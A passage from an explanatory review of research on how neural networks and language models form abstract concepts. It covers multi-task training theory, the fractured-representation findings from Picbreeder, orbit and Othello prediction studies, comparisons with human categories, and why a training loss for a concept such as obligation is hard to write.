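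The experiments with two factors used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. A linear regression trained on three quadrants of the factor space explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, against 97% for one trained on all four. GPT-2-style transformers, trained on the same kind of measurements and not on text, needed only as many tasks as there were factors. With that many tasks, their factor directions were already close to right angles, while the recurrent networks needed many more tasks to reach the same result. More noise during training also helped. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise did as well as networks trained on twelve with less, but they made more mistakes on the tasks themselves.

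The theorem needs noise because without it the best output is always 0 or 1, which carries no information about distance. In practice, noise is not always necessary, since Johnston and Fusi recovered the values of the factors without it. A likely reason is that nine random boundaries cut the space into many small cells, so the pattern of answers already locates an item roughly.

The tasks must also constrain the representation at the same time. If a network is cued to do one task and outputs only that answer, it can discard information the other tasks need. Vafidis and colleagues note that such networks typically don't separate the factors. Johnston and Fusi supplied only one answer per example in one case, but their network still had an output for every task.

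### Correct answers don't fix the geometry

A representation can contain everything the tasks require without being abstract, like the layout of squares and circles with a score of 0. These results don't explain why training tends to avoid such representations.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works out how much solutions can differ in linear networks with two layers of weights. In one solution, the items' hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. But if the solution must also have the smallest possible norm, the representation is fixed except for rotations and reflections.

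*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. The loss includes a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Every network with the lowest possible loss has a score of 1 if the labels are exactly the factors, all combinations of labels are equally common, and there are at least two hidden neurons per label. The inputs must also either be uncorrelated or vary at least as much along the distinctions that the labels make as along any others.

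A small example shows how the penalty can favour abstraction. Printed digits have three yes-or-no labels (even, large and blue), which give eight combinations. Each combination is represented by an input vector of length 1, at right angles to the others. One network has eight neurons, each of which responds to a single combination, such as "even, large and blue", and feeds all three outputs. Another has six neurons, one for each value of each label, such as "even". Each responds to four combinations and feeds one output. Both networks can produce the right answers. If biases are ignored and the weights are scaled to minimise the penalty, the squared weights add up to about 3.46 per neuron in the larger network and 4 in the smaller one. The totals are 27.7 and 24, so the penalty favours the smaller network, whose neurons each represent a single label value.

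Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to several other activation functions, in the limit of very wide layers. The theorem still applies only to networks with the lowest possible loss. Real training may stop long before it reaches such a network, and real inputs may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### How the score develops during training

Yang and colleagues study the course of training directly, for two concepts such as shape and colour. They split the two shape directions, $u_{red}$ and $u_{blue}$, into a signal, which is their average, and an interaction, which is half their difference and measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour. The noise ratio $\nu$ is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the signal. If the signal and the interaction are at right angles, the abstraction score is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. For example, the directions (2,0) and (0,2)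 have signal (1,1) and interaction (1,−1), so the noise ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

The raw inputs have a noise ratio too, and so do the targets, meaning the outputs that the network should produce. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the score at the end of training depends on nothing else:

$$\alpha_{end} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\nu_{input}\,\nu_{target}}$$

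Suppose the four combinations of shape and colour are equally far apart in the input, which gives an input ratio of 1. The network has one output for shape (+1 for squares, −1 for circles) and one for colour. These targets contain no interaction, so their ratio is 0 and the final score is 1. Now add a third output that is +0.5 for red squares and blue circles and −0.5 for the other two combinations. The target ratio becomes $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so $r = 0.5$ and the final score falls to 1/3.

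Suppose a probe is trained on red items and tested on blue ones, and the distance between the blue averages, divided by twice the spread of the items, is 2. The probe's error is then $\Phi(-2 \times 1/3)$, or about 25%, at a score of 1/3, compared with $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2%, at a score of 1.

| Targets | Target ratio | Final score | Probe error on blue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour as separate outputs | 0 | 1 | 2% |
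| The same, plus the third output at half strength | 0.25 | 0.33 | 25% |
| One output for each of the four combinations | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The targets in the top and bottom rows carry the same information about each item. But a linear network trained to name the combination of shape and colour scores 0, while one trained to output shape and colour separately scores 1.

Before training ends, the score can be much higher than the law predicts. The signal and the interaction each grow at a rate proportional to the product of their strengths in the inputs and the targets, so in the example with ratios of 1 and 0.25, the interaction grows at a quarter of the signal's rate. While both are small, growth is exponential, and by the time the signal has grown 10,000-fold, the interaction has grown only tenfold. If they started out equal, the ratio of interaction to signal is now 0.001 and the score is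 0.998. Growth then slows as each gets larger, which lets the interaction catch up until the ratio settles at 0.5.

This early phase requires small initial weights and lasts longer when they are smaller. Someone who trains for a fixed time may therefore see a nearly perfect score and never observe the decline. In small convolutional networks trained on 3dshapes images, the highest score reached during training fell as the initial weights increased.

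Depth helps when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the example, the inputs by themselves have a score of 0 and the targets 0.6. The final score in the last hidden layer is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.53 with six, and it approaches 0.6 as more are added. The later layers of a deep network are also more abstract than the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues saw both effects in the convolutional networks, although these violate several assumptions of the theory. (Among other things, the theory assumes that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer.)

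Nonlinear activation functions change the results for linear networks to different degrees. An S-shaped function changes them little. With ReLU, the final score depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, and targets without interaction guarantee a score of 1 only if the input ratio is at most 1. The inputs in the theorem of Wang and colleagues meet this condition, so the two results are consistent. If the interaction dominates the inputs, a ReLU network can end with a score near −1, where the shape direction for red items is the reverse of the one for blue items.

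Yang and colleagues also prove, for very wide networks, that applying either kind of function to a layer can't strengthen abstraction and generally weakens it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts with 80 word pairs each. One concept was the difference between English and Spanish, with pairs such as "man" and "hombre". In the part of the network just before the representation they measured, they replaced the nonlinear function with one that leaves its input unchanged. The abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. They made this change after training, so the test supports the claim about nonlinear functions but doesn't show how to train a more abstract model.

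### The targets already contain the concepts

In all of this work, the training targets depend on the concepts. Johnston and Fusi built their tasks from the five factors, and they expect a factor that no task uses to remain in the representation without becoming abstract. Wang and colleagues assume that the labels are the factors, and the target ratio in Yang and colleagues' law measures how cleanly the targets separate one concept from the other. Many-task training thus carries the structure of the targets into the representation, so there is no reason to expect an abstract representation of a concept that the targets don't depend on.

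Still, training on many tasks requires less knowledge than labelling concepts does, because someone who collects tasks doesn't have to know what the factors are, as long as many of the tasks depend on the same ones. Johnston and Fusi compare this to an animal that eats berries and learns only whether each one was edible. The experiment with the grid tasks suggests that a fairly large share of the tasks can be irrelevant. But it is hard to know whether the tasks in a given collection share factors, and which ones.

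Sometimes the environment can provide the answers. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), a network receives an observation of its current state and an action, and learns to predict the observation that follows. When actions could lead to distant states, the activity in the last hidden layer came to lie on a map of the states. With only short steps this didn't happen. No label identified a state, but the designers did choose an environment with a simple map. (Whether predicting the next word acts as many tasks in this way is a separate question, since its targets are far noisier than hand-made labels.)

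Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, rely on labels but store each concept differently, as a learned list of 20 numbers for a category such as "apple". The list controls a second module, which receives a picture and outputs "yes" or "no". Training alternates between adjusting the modules and adjusting the lists. For 1,000 categories, accuracy on new pictures was between 86% and 100%, compared with 50% by chance.

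The list is separate from any picture, so it can be used without one. Guo and colleagues trained one network on 100 categories and another on 99 of them, then trained a translator between their lists. When they passed on the list for the missing category, the second network recognised it with an average accuracy of 73%, with no further training of its modules. The list can therefore carry a concept from one network to another, which a direction in the representation of pictures usually can't do. But people had supplied the categories, and a network already trained on pictures extracted the features for both networks, so the second one may already have had most of what it needed to recognise the missing category.

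### One picture, two very different networks

Structure in the target isn't always enough to make a network represent that structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found that a network can reproduce a symmetrical picture without representing its symmetry. They used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image was generated by a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The site showed 15 images, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated their networks to make the next 15. Over many generations, visitors arrived at butterflies, apples and a skull, often without aiming for them.

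Kumar and colleagues took the design of the evolved skull network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to output the same picture. The two outputs look identical, but the activity inside the networks differs greatly. Since the only possible inputs are the pixels, one can draw every neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, the hidden layers show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry seems to appear only in the output.

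Changing a single weight in the evolved network often has an orderly effect, such as opening the skull's mouth or closing one eye, while changing one in the copy distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because disconnected parts of the network encode the same regularity, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too.

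Looking at single neurons could be misleading if the copy contains the same features in a rotated form, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed the weights in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The evolved networks grew from simpler ones and produced a series of other pictures along the way, with people choosing at every step. People could only breed a skull from networks whose mutations produced pictures worth choosing, which favours networks that change in orderly ways. None of this applied to the copy. The paper does not claim that all gradient descent produces fractured representations, and it describes its domain as a toy one.

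Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the idea that the model had no single procedure for adding, but other explanations are possible, and newer models may not make such mistakes. Better answers wouldn't refute the hypothesis, though, because it holds that a model can answer correctly and still have a fractured representation.

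The skull doesn't contradict the results on many tasks either. The network trained to copy it had only one picture to reproduce, and no other task depended on the symmetry. A network can get both halves of a symmetrical picture right by computing each one separately. When many outputs depend on a few factors, a network can do less work by computing each factor once and reusing it, and the experiments suggest that trained networks often do this. The skull shows that structure in the target leads to sharing only if training rewards the network for it.

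*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, replace the human visitors. The models found recognisable images, but their collection was less bold and diverse than the human one. In one case, people went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the models reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues didn't set out to reproduce the quality of the internal representations, so the fracture hypothesis remains untested in their system. Because they kept the selection process but removed the people, examining those networks would be a useful next step.

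A more direct response is to change the training loss. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The reconstruction error is added to the main network's loss, so the network is trained to do its task with activity that is easy to compress. The autoencoder trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular parts, and there would be less pressure on the main network to change them. The method assumes that good representations are regular, but it doesn't need a list of concepts.

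On the Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, though not in every run, and the researchers judged symmetry by eye. To measure the method's effect, Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks usually memorise the training problems quickly and solve the others only much later. With a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, and the best version of the new method cut this to 8,000. Without that penalty, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with the new method never reached 99%.

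Part of the gain may come simply from forcing the activity through a narrow channel, because an autoencoder with fixed random weights also gave a two- to threefold speed-up in some settings. The fastest version needs an input position for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 divisions but not for text. Another version avoids this requirement by compressing one layer's response to one problem at a time, and it reached 99% in 13,000 steps with the weight penalty. Sheppard and colleagues have not tried either version on a language model.

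## Does predicting the next word already produce abstract concepts?

Language models train without concept labels or a hand-made set of tasks. If next-token prediction already produces abstract concepts, a special training method may be unnecessary. There is a good argument that it should, and several recent experiments support that argument. But a network can also predict very well without forming the concept researchers hoped to find.

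### Why a good predictor should need concepts

The words in a text depend on things that the text may never state, such as its topic, its language or the nationality of a person in it. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the words in English documents and 0.1% of the words in French ones, which sometimes quote English. If $q$ is the probability that a document is English, given the part the model has read so far, the best probability for "the" is 0.1% plus 5.9% times $q$. A model that outputs this probability therefore has the information needed to work out $q$. For example, if the best output is 3.05%, $q$ must be 50%. Other words depend on other hidden concepts, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so next-token prediction resembles training on many tasks that share a few factors, except that the text supplies the tasks.

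This only shows that the information must be somewhere in the network. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to prove that it also takes a simple form. They assume that a list of discrete concepts $c$ generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(x|c)\,p(y|c)\,p(c)$$

The concepts may influence each other in any way, but once they are known, the context gives no further help in predicting the next token. The concepts therefore have to include everything in the context that helps predict that token, even the spelling of a name that is about to recur.

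A language model computes its output by taking the dot product of its last representation, $f(x)$, with a learned vector $g(y)$ for each token. This gives $\log p(y|x) = f(x)\cdot g(y) - \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule gives a second expression for the same quantity, which is true for every $c$:

$$\log p(y|x) = \log p(y|c) + \log p(c|x) - \log p(c|x,y)$$

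Now average the second expression over $c$, using the weights $p(c|y)$, and subtract the same thing for a reference token $y_0$. The term $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$f(x)\cdot[g(y)-g(y_0)] = \sum_c [p(c|y)-p(c|y_0)]\log p(c|x) + \text{constant} - \text{error}$$

Each token gives one such equation. If the representation has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 sufficiently different tokens (besides the reference token) are enough to solve for it:

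$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c|x)]_c + b$$

The model thus recovers the log-probability of every combination of concept values, up to a linear transformation $A$ and a constant $b$. This is much weaker than recovering each concept separately. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, and $A$ maps their log-probabilities to only 4,096 numbers, so $A$ can't be inverted in general. The theorem still implies that if two contexts differ in one yes-or-no concept, and each context practically determines its concepts, the difference between their representations lies along a direction specific to that concept. The abstraction score for the concept would then be close to 1.

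The conditions are:

- the model's predictions match the true probabilities;
- the token vectors differ in enough directions;
- the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts;
- replacing one of the chosen tokens with another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not one knows the context.

The last condition requires that swapping two tokens hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts in any context. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the tokens' probabilities is then nearly the same in every context. These ratios determine $f(x)$, so the condition that makes the error small also shrinks the part of the equation that contains the concepts. The theorem doesn't bound the error relative to that part, so it's unclear how much it guarantees for a real vocabulary.

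The equation covers only the last layer because the derivation starts from the dot product between that layer's representation and the token vectors. Earlier layers affect the output through further nonlinear steps, so there is no such equation for them.

Liu, Gong and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 yes-or-no concepts in models from the Pythia and Llama families. For each concept, they computed a direction from pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. Each classifier aligned well with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. This fits the theorem, but some agreement was likely anyway because the directions and classifiers came from the same pairs. They also trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each concept. The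 average correlation stayed below 0.8 for all four, so even if the concepts are linearly encoded, sparse autoencoders, the standard unsupervised tool, don't extract them cleanly.

### Categories before individual words

A learner could form a category early and apply it to each new word, or memorise how each word behaves and generalise later. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for these two patterns in 450 training snapshots of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. In one experiment, they compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but people give things to the public or the family and go to the airport or the scene.

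For every verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the" over many real sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between verbs. The two classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two smaller classes that take "with" (verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray"), both changes began at the same step. The model never learned how individual verbs are used first and then merged them into a class. A simple program that only counts which words follow each verb did learn in that order, so the model's order isn't just a property of the text.

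The abstractions were not always general, however. In "the person that they sold the land to", the noun that would normally follow "to" has moved to the front. The model learned this pattern at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give". It apparently learned a separate rule for each class of verbs.

Gradient descent may favour this order because the features shared by a class of verbs affect the loss whenever any of those verbs occurs, while features specific to one verb affect it only when that verb occurs. The theory of Yang and colleagues has a similar early phase, in which a shared direction grows faster than the deviations from it. But Jian and Manning measured only the model's outputs, so it isn't known whether its representations changed in the same way.

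Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied how trained models learn new concepts. They took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as that a dog can run, and gave each concept an invented name. They trained four models on sentences about these names by ordinary next-token prediction, then tested them with sentence patterns that hadn't occurred in the training. Next, they trained the models on unrelated biographies and measured how much the models forgot about the concepts. The models tended to forget more about the concepts they had learned more strongly.

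Similar concepts interfered with each other. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.76 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 least related ones, compared with 0.58 alongside the 100 most related. But models learned synonyms and antonyms more easily after learning which concepts are kinds of others. The study shows that next-token prediction can teach a model facts about a new name that it still gets right when they are reworded. It is weaker evidence that the models formed new concepts, because they may have learned a name with all the properties of a dog as another word for "dog".

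### Concepts that the prompt never names

A harder test is whether a model can work out a hidden concept from a few examples and use it. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-27B puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is "Ottawa". The cities in each pair are linked by a country, which the prompt doesn't mention. The model could have a separate association for each pair, or it could find the country first and then its capital.

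To distinguish these, the researchers copied activity from one puzzle into another. In one case, the first puzzle paired universities with telephone codes and ended with EPFL, a Swiss university. The second paired cities with their countries' capitals and ended with Birmingham. While the model worked on the second puzzle, the researchers replaced the activity of two attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text) with their activity from the first. If these heads encode only the country, the answer should change from London to Bern, the Swiss capital, which is not the answer to either puzzle.

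In this kind of test, the predicted capital rose into the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Without the replacement, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. So Hong and colleagues found a representation of the country that works whether the model infers the country from a university or a city, and whether it then produces a code or a capital. This is abstraction in a fairly demanding sense, in a model trained on ordinary text, although that text names countries all the time.

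Hong and colleagues also trained small two-layer models on tasks with a hidden number, such as adding the same unknown $k$ to every input. The activity that determined which $k$ the model used lay almost entirely on a line, and moving along it changed $k$ smoothly.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a game whose hidden concept has no name. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", chooses left or right, and wins $5 or $25 for a correct choice. The correct side occasionally switches for all four words without warning. After a switch, a player who has memorised four separate answers will get every word wrong once, while a player who has understood that there are two sets of rules needs only one error to tell that the rules have switched.

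The open models showed this one-error recovery much less often than people did. In the sessions where they showed it, they represented the current set of rules more abstractly. A probe trained to tell the two sets apart on some words was 85% accurate on the other words in these sessions, compared with 75% in the remaining sessions. The abstraction score was 0.50 in the sessions with the recovery and 0.41 in the rest, so even the successful sessions were far from the ideal of 1. Larger models showed the recovery more often, so part of the difference between sessions may be a difference between models.

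Two training experiments help with this problem. When Zeng and Wang trained the models on records of the game with the usual next-token loss, the share of sessions with quick recovery rose from 16% to 76%, and the abstraction score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. When they instead trained only on a loss that directly raises the abstraction score, the share rose from 16% to 43%. Abstract geometry therefore seems to help the models play, and isn't just a by-product of playing well. But the second method requires labels for the hidden rules, and next-token prediction did better without them, perhaps because it also taught the models the game itself.

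However, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that a concept's direction can change with context. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into sentences about, for example, a typical situation involving the word, then measured how the word's representation moved. The words moved in many directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. If every word had moved by the same amount in the same direction, the differences between words would have stayed the same, and so would the concept directions. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones.

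These movements followed a similar pattern across models. Hu and colleagues used the pattern in one model to predict how words would move in another, and did significantly better than chance. A model's similarity to their strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated more closely with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (0.78), than with its size (0.31). This suggests that better training on text leads models towards a common arrangement of concepts. But as with the two copies of Pythia-160M, agreement between models doesn't show that any of them separates the concepts.

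### A good predictor that missed the law of force

Kepler could predict where planets would be long before Newton explained their motion with forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns about those forces. They simulated 10 million solar systems, converted the planets' positions into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

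A probe can't show that a network uses what it encodes, so Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learns from further training. They made 100 small datasets in which the label was a simple function of the system's state, which in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers on new orbits. Copies that rely on the state should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. They often didn't, and they also gave similar answers for orbits with very different states.

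In a more direct test, the network received 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law, which has the form $m_1 m_2/r^2$. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true state recovered the correct law every time, so the test could be passed.

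In similar tests on the board game Othello, networks trained on move sequences almost always proposed legal moves. When they were then trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves, which is all that predicting a legal next move requires. A transformer can look back over the whole game at every move, so it has little need to store the complete board from one move to the next.

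This is compatible with the success of linear probes on Othello, because a probe can read the board from a network's representation even if the network doesn't generalise from the board. Training on moves still helped when the task was to say which colour had more pieces. A transformer first trained on moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its map of space was poor, and without distances it can't compute gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs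 during training, which stopped errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is easy to see from the equations of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

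$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network with only two positions has to compute $a$ to be accurate. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because it averages out the noise. So a lower prediction error favoured Kepler's concepts over Newton's.

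This changes what the orbit study can show, because a network that encodes the length and width of an ellipse has formed good abstract concepts, though not the ones needed to calculate forces. However, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study and did not repeat its retraining test. A network given two positions may encode the force and still fail to use it in a new task.

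### Human categories and the categories in a model

A model and a person may have the same concept but organise it differently. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychology experiments in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories, judging, for example, how typical a robin is of birds. They clustered the models' representations of the items and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers.

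If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer than "penguin" to "bird". But for most models, the correlation between a word's closeness to its category name and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories on a trade-off:

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta \times \text{spread}$$

$I(X;C)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. It is 1 bit for eight items split into two groups of four, and 2 bits for eight items split into four pairs. The spread is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their category. $L$ is low when the categories are few and compact, and it was always lower for the models' clusters than for the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep distinctions that are useful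 for flexible reasoning.

The comparison slightly favours the models, because the clustering method used for them minimises the spread, which is part of $L$. People don't form categories to make points in a model's representation space compact. $L$ also had no significant correlation with the models' scores on MMLU, so it isn't clear that compressing more makes a model perform worse. The typicality result is harder to dismiss, although it concerns distances between representations of words, not how a model would answer questions about the things those words name.

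Prediction itself is not to blame either. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, and it matched the human categories better than many models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec, which predates modern language models and also learned from neighbouring words, did about as well as recent ones. The models differ in which words they have to predict and which words they predict them from.

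### What each side can concede

The result on orbits is compatible with the view that next-token prediction is enough. The argument from hidden concepts implies only that a model needs some set of concepts that is sufficient for prediction, and there may be several. The people who wrote the physics text that language models learn from already had the concept of force, so it directly affects which words come next. A list of planetary positions has no such writers. The argument is therefore strong for concepts that people often use, and much weaker for concepts that no text relies on.

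A sceptic can accept that language models form categories and infer hidden variables without labels, and still doubt that they form new abstractions. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that success at a task doesn't show that a model has new internal abstractions, since a calculator also succeeds at arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of compressed internal representations that the system reuses for different problems, as physicists reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, light and sound. The country representation in Gemma is a modest example of such reuse. It doesn't show that the model could apply an idea from one science in another, which is closer to what they mean by intelligence.

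### Do the findings carry over to current models?

Much of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Several of the favourable results are stronger in larger or better models. The 2-billion-weight version of Gemma had only a weak and noisy form of the mechanism that Hong and colleagues found in the 27-billion-weight version. In the game with nonsense words, commercial models such as GPT-5.1 were generally more likely to recover quickly than open ones. Interference between similar concepts lowered average probability by 0.18 in GPT-2 Large, but by only 0.07 in Qwen3-4B, a much newer model. These trends are unlikely to have reversed in the strongest models since then.

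The unfavourable results are harder to extrapolate. Shani and colleagues found that larger models' categories were little more human than smaller ones', but they needed access to the models' representations and so couldn't include closed models like GPT-5 or Claude. The orbit network had never read anything about physics, so its failure is weak evidence about a language model that has read the textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to supply the rest. Most of the answers were poor. These models could certainly state Newton's law, so they failed because they didn't recognise that it applied. Newer models may well manage this. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language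 models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the study asked only whether AI had got from prediction to understanding "so far", not whether it ever could.

It would also be hard to attribute a current model's success to next-token prediction alone, because developers now follow that training with a lot of reinforcement learning, which could strengthen some concepts or create new ones. Researchers could separate the two effects by running Hong and colleagues' experiment on a large open-weight model before and after reinforcement learning.

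## Why is it hard to write a concept-forming objective for text?

Even if next-token prediction forms many concepts, someone may want to make sure of a particular one. The obvious approach is to add a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}$$

A program must be able to compute the second term, and the term must fall when the concept forms. Obligation is a good test case because it is familiar to everyone and appears in most stories and contracts.

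### Trying to write a loss for obligation

The simplest objective for a concept such as obligation would use keywords. A program could mark every sentence that contains "must", "owe", "duty" or "promise", and a loss term could reward the network for representing the marked sentences alike. The program would miss "He lent me his ladder in March and has asked about it twice", although the speaker plainly ought to return the ladder. It would also wrongly mark "It must be raining", which expresses no obligation. A longer list would catch more cases, but the network could still lower the loss term just by detecting the listed words.

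People could label the sentences instead, and they would get the ladder right, but only because they already have the concept. Labelling can therefore teach a network a concept that people know, but it can't discover a new one. The network may also learn something other than the intended concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that applied the label "wolf" based on the snow behind the wolves. The paper compares this problem to one posed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist sees a native speaker point towards a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or endlessly many other things that fit the same evidence. Similarly, a network trained on labels for obligation could learn to detect two people and a future act, because most obligations in text involve them. The labellers may also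 disagree, for example about whether a promise made at gunpoint is binding. *Concept Alignment* points out that even people who share a language may not share a notion of love or democracy.

For pictures, pairs that differ in a single factor helped to separate the factors. In text, changing one word can change several factors at once. "She promised to come" and "She threatened to come" differ in one word, and only the first puts her under an obligation, but the change of verb also changes whether the hearer wants her to come. If $o$ is the direction for obligation and $w$ the direction for the hearer's wishes, the two sentences differ by roughly $o + w$, and the pair alone can't be used to separate $o$ from $w$. Replacing "promised" with "said she might" removes the obligation without changing the hearer's wishes, but it also makes it less likely that she will come.

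Averaging over many kinds of pair would help if the side effects cancelled, but the wish for an act tends to change along with the obligation, because people mostly take on obligations to do things that somebody wants done. If the two change in the same direction in nine pairs out of ten and in opposite directions in the tenth, the average difference is $o + 0.8w$, where $o$ is the change due to the obligation and $w$ is the change due to the wish. If $o$ and $w$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between this average and $o$ is only 0.78.

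A last attempt is to add a loss term that rewards the network for predicting the consequences of a broken obligation from the text before them. People who break obligations tend to apologise or make excuses, and the people they let down complain. Next-token prediction already rewards predicting these reactions, because they are text, so the new term adds nothing except perhaps more weight on them.

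### No agreed list of concepts

Instead of targeting single concepts, one could look for a general rule that finds all of them. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data showed that independence between concepts can't be the whole rule. Independence also suits language badly, because related concepts often occur together. Suppose 2% of sentences involve an obligation and 0.5% involve a promise. If the two were independent, only 2% of the sentences with a promise would also involve an obligation, but practically all of them do.

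Sparsity is the usual alternative, and sparse autoencoders are its best-known application. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of the units can be divided into smaller ones).

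To test completeness, they trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger ones into smaller ones. Some entries made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already covered the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

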